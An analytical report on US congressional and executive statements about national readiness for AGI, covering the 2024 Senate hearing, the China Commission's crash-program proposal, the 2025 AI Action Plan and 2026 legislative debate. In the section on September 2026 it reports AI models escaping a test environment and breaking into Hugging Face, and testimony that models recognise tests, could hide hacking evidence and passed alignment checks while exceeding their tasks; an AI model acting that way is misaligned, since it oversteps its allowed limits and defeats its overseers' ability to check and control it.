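# US Congress and government statements on national readiness for AGI

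## What AGI and national readiness mean in these documents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all mental work. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Between September 2024 and July 2025, three parts of the US government put statements on the record about AGI, or about preparing for advanced AI more broadly. On 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard sworn testimony from former insiders of AI companies. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), a bipartisan advisory body, sent Congress its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which listed a crash program to build AGI as its first recommendation. On 23 July 2025, the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

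Within about ten months, the hearing produced evidence, the Commission proposed a goal and the White House assigned tasks. These were not planned as a set, but together they touch on most of what national readiness would involve. Here, "readiness" and "preparedness" both mean the government's ability to see AGI coming, test it, secure it, respond when it goes wrong and absorb its effects. The three statements do not share a definition of AGI, and they carry very different legal weight.

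### Three definitions of AGI

The loosest definition came from Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) describes AGI as AI that is "roughly as smart as a human", without specifying which human or which abilities. She also told the senators in her spoken remarks that the term "isn't well-defined", according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), which was published the day after the hearing.

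William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, gave the Senate the company's definition of AGI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) quoted it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition considers only work that somebody would pay for. "Most" allows a system to fail at some of that work, while "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to steer each step. Saunders explained the phrase as meaning systems that could act on their own over long periods and "do most jobs that humans can do". That is a slightly lower bar, since doing a job is easier than outperforming the person who holds it.

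The Commission gave the most demanding definition of AGI. It wrote that people generally define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two halves of that definition set different standards, because a system could equal human abilities in every domain and still not beat the best person at anything. If the second applies, the Commission's AGI is close to what Toner separately called superintelligence, which loosely means AI far smarter or more capable than any human.

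The definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a company builds a system that runs by itself for weeks and does most paid work better than the people who do it now. It is good at mathematics, but the best mathematicians still find proofs that it cannot. This system is AGI under OpenAI's definition, because few people earn a living from research mathematics and it can still do "most economically valuable work" better than humans. The Commission's definition excludes it, because AGI must beat the sharpest minds at every task. Toner's definition would probably include it because of the word "roughly".

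A system that beats every living mathematician but cannot keep a small firm's books without supervision fails both the Commission's test and OpenAI's, because excelling in one field is not enough for either. The Commission counted only cognitive domains, but much economically valuable work is physical. A system could therefore meet the Commission's test and still be unable to do many jobs, so that test is not simply a stricter version of OpenAI's.

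When Saunders called it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, he had OpenAI's threshold in mind, so his estimate can't be applied to the Commission's. Much of the upheaval in employment would come with the system in the first example, which doesn't yet count as AGI under the Commission's wording. Officials who waited for AGI as the Commission defines it would therefore respond late.

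Toner testified that arguments over definitions often derail policy conversations about AGI, and that for making policy now "nailing down the perfect definition is not what matters". She thought it mattered more that companies were putting billions of dollars and thousands of very able people into building machines that do a growing share of human tasks, and seemed to be making progress. Her argument suits the kind of measure she favored, because an agency can require companies to disclose their safety tests, or license outside auditors, without anyone declaring that AGI has arrived. It is less suited to a program whose goal is AGI, because Congress could not tell whether the program had succeeded, or when to stop funding it, without first deciding what counts as AGI.

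A third approach replaces the single threshold with a list of capabilities that would worry a government. In a discussion written up by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants thought that definitions based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate substantial parts of research and development, operate on its own for long periods, or shape military outcomes. A system could do any of these and still be worse than the best humans at many tasks.

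The three pillars of the White House's Action Plan don't mention "AGI" or "superintelligence". The plan refers instead to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time. Because some models always fit that description, the term is useful to an agency deciding which models to test this year, but it doesn't mark a point at which the government would have to start behaving differently.

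### What each kind of statement can do

Testimony gives Congress information but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Senators may turn it into a bill or take no action. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, swore in the witnesses and put their full written statements in the record. A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution, which makes what Toner and Saunders reported about their time at OpenAI more credible. The oath doesn't make their forecasts of when AGI will arrive more reliable, because a witness can sincerely believe a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

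Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 as an advisory body "to monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what trade and economic relations with China mean for national security. All 12 members of the bipartisan panel voted for the 2024 report, which gives it some political weight, but its 32 recommendations are legally only "for congressional consideration". The Commission cannot appropriate money, sign contracts or tell the Pentagon which orders suppliers must fill first, so in the case of AGI it recommends that Congress arrange all of that. Because its job is to study China, the Commission will tend to see AGI as a contest with China, and it has little reason to consider other questions, such as what happens to American clerical workers.

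A White House plan can direct the agencies that the president runs, but only within existing law and funding. The Action Plan grew out of a January 2025 executive order that gave officials 180 days to write it. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* described its key proposals as only proposals, which stay within the tools that federal agencies already have. The plan tells agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when they hand out funds, "consistent with applicable law". The Labor Department is to pay for rapid retraining out of "available discretionary funding, where appropriate", and states are to run workforce pilots under "existing authorities". If no statute lets an agency compel a developer to hand over a model for testing, the plan cannot supply that power, and the agency has to ask the developer to cooperate voluntarily.

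Executive orders gave some parts of the plan more force than others from the first day. As CSET noted, President Trump signed three to go with it, on data center permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in models the government buys. An executive order binds federal agencies until a president revokes it, as Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI. None of the three was about testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities or responding to AI incidents.

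The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act that became law on 18 December 2025, gives named officials legal duties with deadlines, which none of the three statements could do by itself. Under it, the Secretary of Defense "shall establish" an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

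Even so, the section covers only the Defense Department, and it lapses at the end of 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) listed oversight of how the department carries out the act's provisions among the issues for Congress. The section also leaves AGI undefined. It mentions AGI four times, once in a passage about systems that "approach or achieve" it, but its definitions clause covers only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", so the steering committee will have to decide for itself what counts as AGI.

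### Where Congress started

Senators had noticed the missing definition well before that. In the fall of 2023, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, held nine forums with more than 150 experts. On 15 May 2024, it published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap for the Senate's work on AI.

The Senate AI Working Group's main request on AGI is one bullet point in the national security chapter of its roadmap. The group recognized "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" around AGI, and that there is no wide agreement on what AGI is or what threshold would mark its arrival. It therefore encouraged the relevant committees to "better define AGI in consultation with experts", to assess how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and to develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis".

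The senators' working group thus wanted the definition first, then the assessment, then the policy. Four months later, Toner argued before the Judiciary subcommittee for starting on policy without the definition. The senators' order has some merit, because a law that attaches duties to AGI needs a threshold that an agency can apply and a company can contest in court. But Toner also testified that nobody has "scientifically grounded, agreed-upon methods" for telling how fast AI is moving toward AGI. If she was right, Congress would have to wait for science that barely exists before it had a good definition. The working group partly acknowledged this problem elsewhere in the roadmap, where it suggested that committees look for proxy metrics wherever tests cannot yet measure capabilities directly.

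The Senate AI Working Group made other requests related to readiness in its roadmap. It asked committees to determine when the law should require a model to be evaluated before deployment, and to consider legislation to keep the intelligence agencies monitoring adversaries' work on AI, including AGI. It also asked for a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified, much as the Energy Department treats Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets.

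None of this was binding. The group was not a committee and meant only to complement the committees' work, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap proposed no specific legislation. The roadmap mostly uses the verbs "encourage", "consider" and "explore", and it sets no deadline for its request on AGI. Congress wrote AGI into the defense act 19 months later but did not define the term.

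### Six parts of readiness

These documents set no official standard for judging whether the country is ready for AGI. The six parts below are an interpretation of what the witnesses, the Commission, the working group and the White House each treated as necessary. No government body has adopted them as a checklist.

Measuring progress means knowing how capable AI is and how quickly it is improving. It comes first because the rest depends on it. Toner called the science of measuring this "extremely immature", and the Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary on the Action Plan, also described the science of evaluating AI capabilities as in its infancy. A government that was good at this could estimate roughly how near AGI is without relying on the companies' claims.

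Testing is narrower and checks whether a particular model can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The important details are who does the testing, whether it happens before release, and whether the developer can refuse. Saunders wanted the law to require third-party tests before and after deployment, with the results shared. The White House gave the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI would work "in partnership with" the developers, so a company can decline to take part. Research on keeping AI under human control also belongs here, since the government would need a way to tell whether a proposed method works. Saunders testified that nobody yet knows how to ensure that AGI will be safe and controlled.

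Protecting models from theft mostly means protecting their weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model, so reaching AGI first would be much less of an advantage if a rival could steal them. Saunders warned that AGI would be a valuable target for foreign adversaries, and the Institute for Law & AI believes AI companies are not equipped to keep their weights and algorithmic secrets from China.

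Toner's proposed transparency rules would have required developers of high-stakes systems to disclose real-world incidents. The Action Plan concentrates on what to do once an incident is known, with response playbooks and standards for incident teams. Without a duty to report, officials may learn of a failure only when a company chooses to tell them or when the damage becomes visible.

Absorbing economic disruption covers job losses, retraining and the data needed to anticipate both. Saunders expected "radical changes to the economy and employment". The Senate working group also worried about displaced workers, and the White House planned a research hub to study AI's effects on the labor market. The hard part is scale, because programs that suit an ordinary shift between industries might be far too small for a system that does most jobs, which is how OpenAI defines AGI.

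The Commission and the White House stressed staying ahead of China more than any other part of readiness. The summary on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page begins with a "race to achieve global dominance". Toner, who has studied Chinese AI, thought China was far from ready to overtake the United States and argued that targeted regulation need not slow American companies down. A lead over China is also an odd measure of readiness, because the United States could hold it while failing at the other five parts. Pursuing that lead can even conflict with them, most obviously when a test would delay a release.

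## What industry insiders told the Senate, and what Congress did next

On 17 September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from people who had left AI companies. It had previously heard from AI executives, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses: Toner, Saunders, the former Google research scientist Margaret Mitchell, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, until 2023. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the executives always seemed to have a financial interest in what they told the subcommittee, and he thought these witnesses had less of one.

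### The hearing of September 2024

*Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) is a transcript of the session. Toner began by saying that people in policy circles often treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are seriously trying to build it. She said many people inside those companies thought they might succeed in 10 or 20 years, and some thought they might in one to three. Many of them also expected AGI to be extremely disruptive at the least, and at worst to cause human extinction.

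The companies often argued that it was too early to regulate AI because the science was still young. Toner drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can reliably measure how capable these systems are or make sure they won't cause massive harm, companies will base most decisions on profit and the pressure to outrun competitors. She didn't know how long the country had to prepare, but she thought "wait and see" was not an option.

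This argument holds even if the short forecasts prove wrong, as long as nobody can rule them out now and the first precautions impose little burden. That is why Toner kept her six proposals modest. She wanted Congress to require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, fund research on measuring AI and making it safe, and support independent auditors. She also wanted it to protect whistleblowers, bring more technical experts into government and clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

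Toner's evidence of commercial pressure included press reports that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a board it had set up with OpenAI to approve joint product releases. Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and brings in outside experts. Toner replied that this could be an accurate description of the company, but that it left open how much testing was enough and who decided. She said that whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

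Saunders testified that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers there bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had worked on the Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI that might be smarter than its supervisors. The team no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. Saunders said OpenAI would say it was improving, but he and other former employees doubted it would be ready in time.

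Saunders said AGI was plausible within three years, but he was less confident than that sounds. When Blumenthal asked for predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders gave "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and added that it would probably take longer. He thought that chance was high enough to justify rules now.

Saunders overstated one piece of evidence. He told the senators that o1, a model OpenAI had announced days earlier, had gone from failing to qualify for a programming competition to winning a gold medal. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), describes a version of o1 with extra training in programming. That version ranked in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. It passed the gold-medal threshold only when OpenAI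 allowed 10,000.

Later measurements fit the faster forecasts better than the slower ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. These are largely software tasks, so the trend doesn't show that AI can do most jobs, Saunders's threshold for AGI.

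Mitchell and Harris cared much less about when AGI would arrive. Mitchell said she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She preferred models built for particular tasks, because researchers can test those more rigorously. Harris talked about deepfakes, election interference and sexual images of children, and told the senators that voluntary self-regulation doesn't work. He said laws need "shalls rather than mays", having watched lobbyists in California persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may".

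Harris also thought the date of AGI might not matter much for policy. Researchers who worry about human extinction wanted almost the same policies as he did: licensing, liability and ways of marking what AI has made. But while marking AI-generated images helps against deepfakes, it does nothing about a stolen model or one that hides its misbehavior from its developer, the dangers Saunders had worked on.

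Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked how the government could regulate an industry without people who understood it about as well as the companies did. He pointed out that the government had employed the experts itself in the Manhattan Project. Mitchell thought the government could hire the right people, though companies were offering million-dollar packages, and suggested placing auditors inside the companies under confidentiality agreements. Toner said pay was only part of the problem, because she knew several people who wanted to work for the government but found the hiring process "impossible". Nearly everything the witnesses proposed depends on solving this, since a licensing office or an audit rule would do little good if officials can't tell a rigorous safety test from a weak one.

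### From a framework to a bill

Blumenthal and Hawley already had a draft framework. It would have required companies that develop high-risk AI to get a license and disclose more about their systems, created an independent oversight body, set rules for watermarking, and allowed companies to be held liable for harm. Saunders and Harris both endorsed it. Blumenthal told the hearing that the text of a bill would be ready "very, very shortly".

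Two years later, the senators were still asking for a vote on S. 2938, their bill covering the oversight part of the framework. The bill would establish a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In September 2026, the senators wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

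Whistleblower protection had support from across the panel in 2024. Saunders testified that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose their equity. He also hadn't known which part of the government to approach. Toner pointed out that existing protections mostly cover people who report that a company has broken the law, and a company can neglect AI safety without breaking any law. In Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a researcher on whistleblowing who attended the hearing argued that this gap makes protection especially important while regulation lags behind the industry. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would also cover employees who report serious dangers to public safety.

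The AGI measure Congress enacted was the Pentagon steering committee in the December 2025 defense act. It did not give the public or an outside regulator any new way to see what the companies are doing.

### The warnings of September 2026

An accident and a resignation revived the issue. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that Saturday urging AI companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed.

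Some of Coxon's former colleagues backed him in public. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, who wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction". Current employees were now saying under their own names what Toner, in 2024, had to attribute to unnamed insiders. The Hugging Face break-in was also evidence that models could act outside the limits their developers had set. None of this shows that extinction is likely, but it made the talk of AGI harder to dismiss as marketing.

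Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but their proposals differed greatly in how much they would require of the companies. A "kill switch" bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Such a switch works only if someone notices in time that a system has gone wrong. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also a Democrat and a Republican, promoted the Frontier Act, a broader national framework for advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which would need the kind of definition that Toner thought Congress could do without for now.

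Senate negotiators were discussing a proposal closer in strength to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the draft would place a "duty of care" on AI developers, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This looks like a bargain in which companies accept a possible federal veto in exchange for avoiding rules that differ from state to state.

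*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to the two senators leading them, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### Kokotajlo's testimony

The next day Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, testified to a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management that Hawley chaired. Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He spoke mainly about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of producing the next AI systems. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

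AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, while people still manage the work. If AI took over all of the research, people would be more like a board of directors, relying on the AI's explanations. They would also get worse at noticing when a system pursues goals they didn't give it. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test shows little about how they will behave elsewhere. Developers are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the text it writes as it works. Models are also becoming so good at hacking that they might hide the evidence. Kokotajlo said that the AIs in the Hugging Face incident had known they were exceeding their tasks. He added that they had apparently had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

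He made two recommendations, and the one on transparency was much like Toner's from 2024. He said that there had been several such incidents, but that METR could investigate only one and had six days on the premises. A law that required disclosure would at least stop the company from choosing which incident is examined.

Kokotajlo also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to use less of their computing power for AI research and development. Recent estimates put the share at around half, and he suggested something like 10%, with the rest going to products, safety research and lower prices. A limit on the share is easier to write into law than a general pause. But officials would need access to the companies' records, and companies would have a reason to relabel research as something else. The amount of computing power used for research could also keep growing under the limit. If a company's total computing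 power grew fivefold, 10% of it would equal the half used for research today.

### Why leaders held back

House Speaker Mike Johnson's main argument against rushing into an emergency session to regulate AI was that "we will lose the race to China", as he told CNN. He suggested that lawmakers sit down with top AI executives. Two years earlier, Hawley had been bothered by the financial interest of witnesses like these. President Trump went further than Johnson, dismissing the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

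Some Democrats doubted the warnings too. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is a fair objection to some of the proposals. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protection make sense even if the chance of disaster is small, because they impose little burden and also help with ordinary harms. A pause on advanced AI would impose a far greater burden, so a lawmaker would need much more confidence in the forecasts to vote for one.

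Democrats had been divided for months. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members willing to compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping regulation. Congress also splits responsibility for AI among committees on security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which rarely act together. The House had little time to act, with only four working days left in mid-September before members went home to campaign.

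### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers in the midterms of 3 November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which over half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Democrats take control and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, as *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) noted. Subpoenas could get around part of the problem Kokotajlo described, because a committee can demand documents from a company without waiting for a new law.

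The idea with the most momentum was a select committee, which a chamber sets up to deal with a particular subject. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a bipartisan one in September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same later that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu privately pitched a House version to his party's leaders. In a letter of 19 November (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), Senator John Hickenlooper asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to set out their plans on AI as part of the contest for majority leader. He wanted them to support outside evaluation of models and to consider a select committee and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human control. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed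 a committee drawn from both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research.

A select committee would partly answer Durbin's question, since its staff could spend all their time learning about AI. The skeptical House Democrat supported one for that reason, and thought it would be wasteful for every committee to build the same expertise. Other members resented the idea because it might intrude on their committees' jurisdiction. Hickenlooper wanted the panel to "complement" the existing committees. But if those committees keep control of legislation, the new one might be unable to advance a bill even after investigating the companies thoroughly.

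Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, were more concerned about secrecy. They criticized Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023, and wanted the next leader to hold the debate in public. One practical benefit of public testimony is that anyone can now compare what Toner and Saunders predicted with what happened.

As of early December, none of the AI safety bills that lawmakers had promoted in September had become law. Senate Democrats were still debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Bills that don't pass before 3 January expire, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most legislation needs 60 votes,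 so they would need at least four Republicans. Trump could also veto whatever they passed.

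## The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Two months after Toner and Saunders asked the Senate for rules on AI companies, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to help those companies reach AGI sooner. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", referring to the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War.

### How the Commission works

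Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers approved closer trade but wanted a body to monitor both China and the executive branch. In each chamber, the Democratic and Republican leaders each appoint three members. For example, Senate Republican leader John Thune reappointed Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense, according to the Commission's *Commission Members* page. The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report.

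The Commission heard 59 witnesses for its 2024 report. Only one of its six hearings was on emerging technologies, and commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg co-chaired it. A witness from CSET described investment in Chinese AI and the pressures on its growth, including American limits on investment. The other hearings covered subjects such as unsafe consumer goods, the Middle East and China's stockpiling.

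The commissioners voted unanimously for the whole report, so the vote doesn't show how many would have backed the AGI program by itself. But they agreed that it was among their ten most important recommendations and listed it first.

### The evidence on AGI

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's full report, proposes the AGI program at the start but doesn't mention AGI again in its section on AI or its closing discussion. Those sections contain no evidence that China's government had a plan to build AGI, and no estimate of how long either country would need to build it.

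The Commission compared the two countries on chips, computing power, models and data, and found the United States ahead in most of them. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders had told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies trailed in generative AI by at least a year. Two months later, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more. Chinese companies also relied heavily on American open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Commission thought censorship might hold them back further, since each company had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that its model gave "safe" answers.

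Some of the figures did suggest that China was catching up. It employed less than 3 percent of the world's elite AI researchers in 2019 and 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent. By June 2024, analysts thought two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by some measures. A Chinese state-backed chip fund had just raised $47.5 billion.

This is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but weak evidence that it was racing to AGI. The Chinese plans the Commission described had other aims. The State Council's 2017 strategy was meant to make China a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and the 2024 "AI+" initiative was meant to bring digital technology into traditional industries.

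The commissioners may have known more than they published, because they received classified briefings and can put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But none of the briefing topics they listed was about AI. The published chapter also calls the OpenAI model that surprised China's industry in late 2022 "ChatGPT-3". No model by that name existed, and a specialist would probably have caught the mistake.

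### Contracts and priority orders

The first of the Commission's two proposed instruments was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, to use with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and an agency generally can't commit money it doesn't yet have. That is a problem for a company deciding whether to build a data center that will take two years to finish and several more to pay for itself. With multiyear authority, the agency can commit to buying computing power for, say, five years, and usually owes the company a cancellation payment if Congress stops the funding. This reduces the company's risk, but a later Congress that wants to slow the program down has to pay to end the contract.

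The second instrument was a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can rate an order DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both.

Suppose an American supplier can deliver 10,000 AI chips in March and has already promised all of them. The Navy has a DO order for 4,000, and a cloud company has a commercial order for 6,000. The AGI program then places a DX order for 7,000, also for March. The supplier has to accept it and fill it first. The Navy gets the remaining 3,000 chips and waits for the other 1,000, while the cloud company gets none in March. If the program's order had been rated only DO, it could have displaced the cloud company's order but not the Navy's, which came first.

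The supplier would also have to pass the rating down to its own parts suppliers, which gives the system much of its power. But the Commission noted that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made almost all of the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. American priority rules don't bind a factory in Taiwan, so the rating would mainly have changed who received the chips that American companies had already secured, and would have done little to increase the number of chips.

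It would also have put some American AI companies at a disadvantage. A company outside the program would have been in the same position as the cloud company in the example, even if it was doing better research. And the more items received a DX rating, the less the rating would have helped, because DX orders would have competed with one another and with the few weapons programs that already have that priority.

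A rating provides no money, and the Commission asked for "associated funding" without naming a sum. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* also noted the lack of specific funding plans. Without a sum, the proposal is hard to judge, since private companies were already spending enormous amounts. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years. A few billion dollars from the government would barely have changed the pace, and a program large enough to matter would have been among the government's most expensive.

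### The case for the program, and the case against

Helberg, who was also an adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, defended the idea to Reuters when the report came out. He said China was racing toward AGI. He also warned, in Digital Watch's summary, that the global balance of power could shift because the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can gain a lasting advantage. Schriver and Kuiken defended the recommendation in a February interview with Axios (2025). The politics looked favorable, since Axios found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

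Helberg's argument doesn't depend entirely on what China is doing now. If AGI would give its first owner a decisive military or economic advantage, the United States might want to be first even if China were not yet pursuing AGI, because China could start later. But Congress would then need some reason to think American companies would be too slow without help, and the Commission's own evidence was that they were leading.

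The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. Its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the Americans went on to finish theirs even after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that the German program was nowhere near one. A government that starts a crash program because of a rival needs to keep checking what the rival is doing, and the Commission's recommendation included no such review.

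The comparison also fails because AGI differs from a bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could tell whether they had succeeded by whether the bomb exploded. AGI has no agreed test, and the Commission's demanding definition would be very hard to check. Unlike a bomb, AGI could also act by itself. If nobody knows how to control it, as Saunders had testified, the country that built it first might not be able to control it either.

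The recommendation's most serious gap is its lack of safety terms. Companies could have received money without letting anyone test their models, and the recommendation included no funding for research on keeping AGI under control. It also set no security standards, despite Saunders's warning about theft from OpenAI. Congress could have added all of this when it wrote the law, but the commissioners knew about the issue, because the same chapter describes talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva about AI risks.

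Senator Durbin had admired the Manhattan Project for employing its own experts. The Commission's version would mostly have sent money to companies, so officials could have paid for AGI without gaining the expertise to judge it.

### Was China close behind?

Toner, who had told the Senate that China was far from overtaking the United States, had been skeptical of Chinese claims for some time. The Commission cited a 2023 article she wrote with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding about the "illusion" of China's AI prowess. One of their examples was WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3. They argued that more parameters don't make a better model without matching increases in data and computing power, and that the researchers who questioned WuDao had helped make it look stronger than it was.

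Toner and the Commission broadly agreed that China was behind the United States in 2024. Toner thought this lead gave the United States room to take precautions, whereas the Commission wanted to spend public money on extending it.

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, down from the one or two years that the Commission's sources had estimated. On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that Chinese open models offered "near-frontier performance" at a low price, and that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. The main method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

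Toner was right that China would not soon overtake the United States, but the gap narrowed more than her testimony might have led readers to expect. Even so, her argument for regulation holds up better than the Commission's argument for a crash program. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American models, faster American progress gives them better models to copy. Protecting the models would do more to preserve the lead than speeding up would, but the Commission had asked only for faster development.

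Helberg's picture of a single race to AGI also looks doubtful. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission moved toward this view in *Two Loops* (2026), where they repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but worried mainly about factories. Open models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can adopt them widely without the best chips. That produces industrial data that no American company has. If the researchers are right, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose ground in manufacturing.

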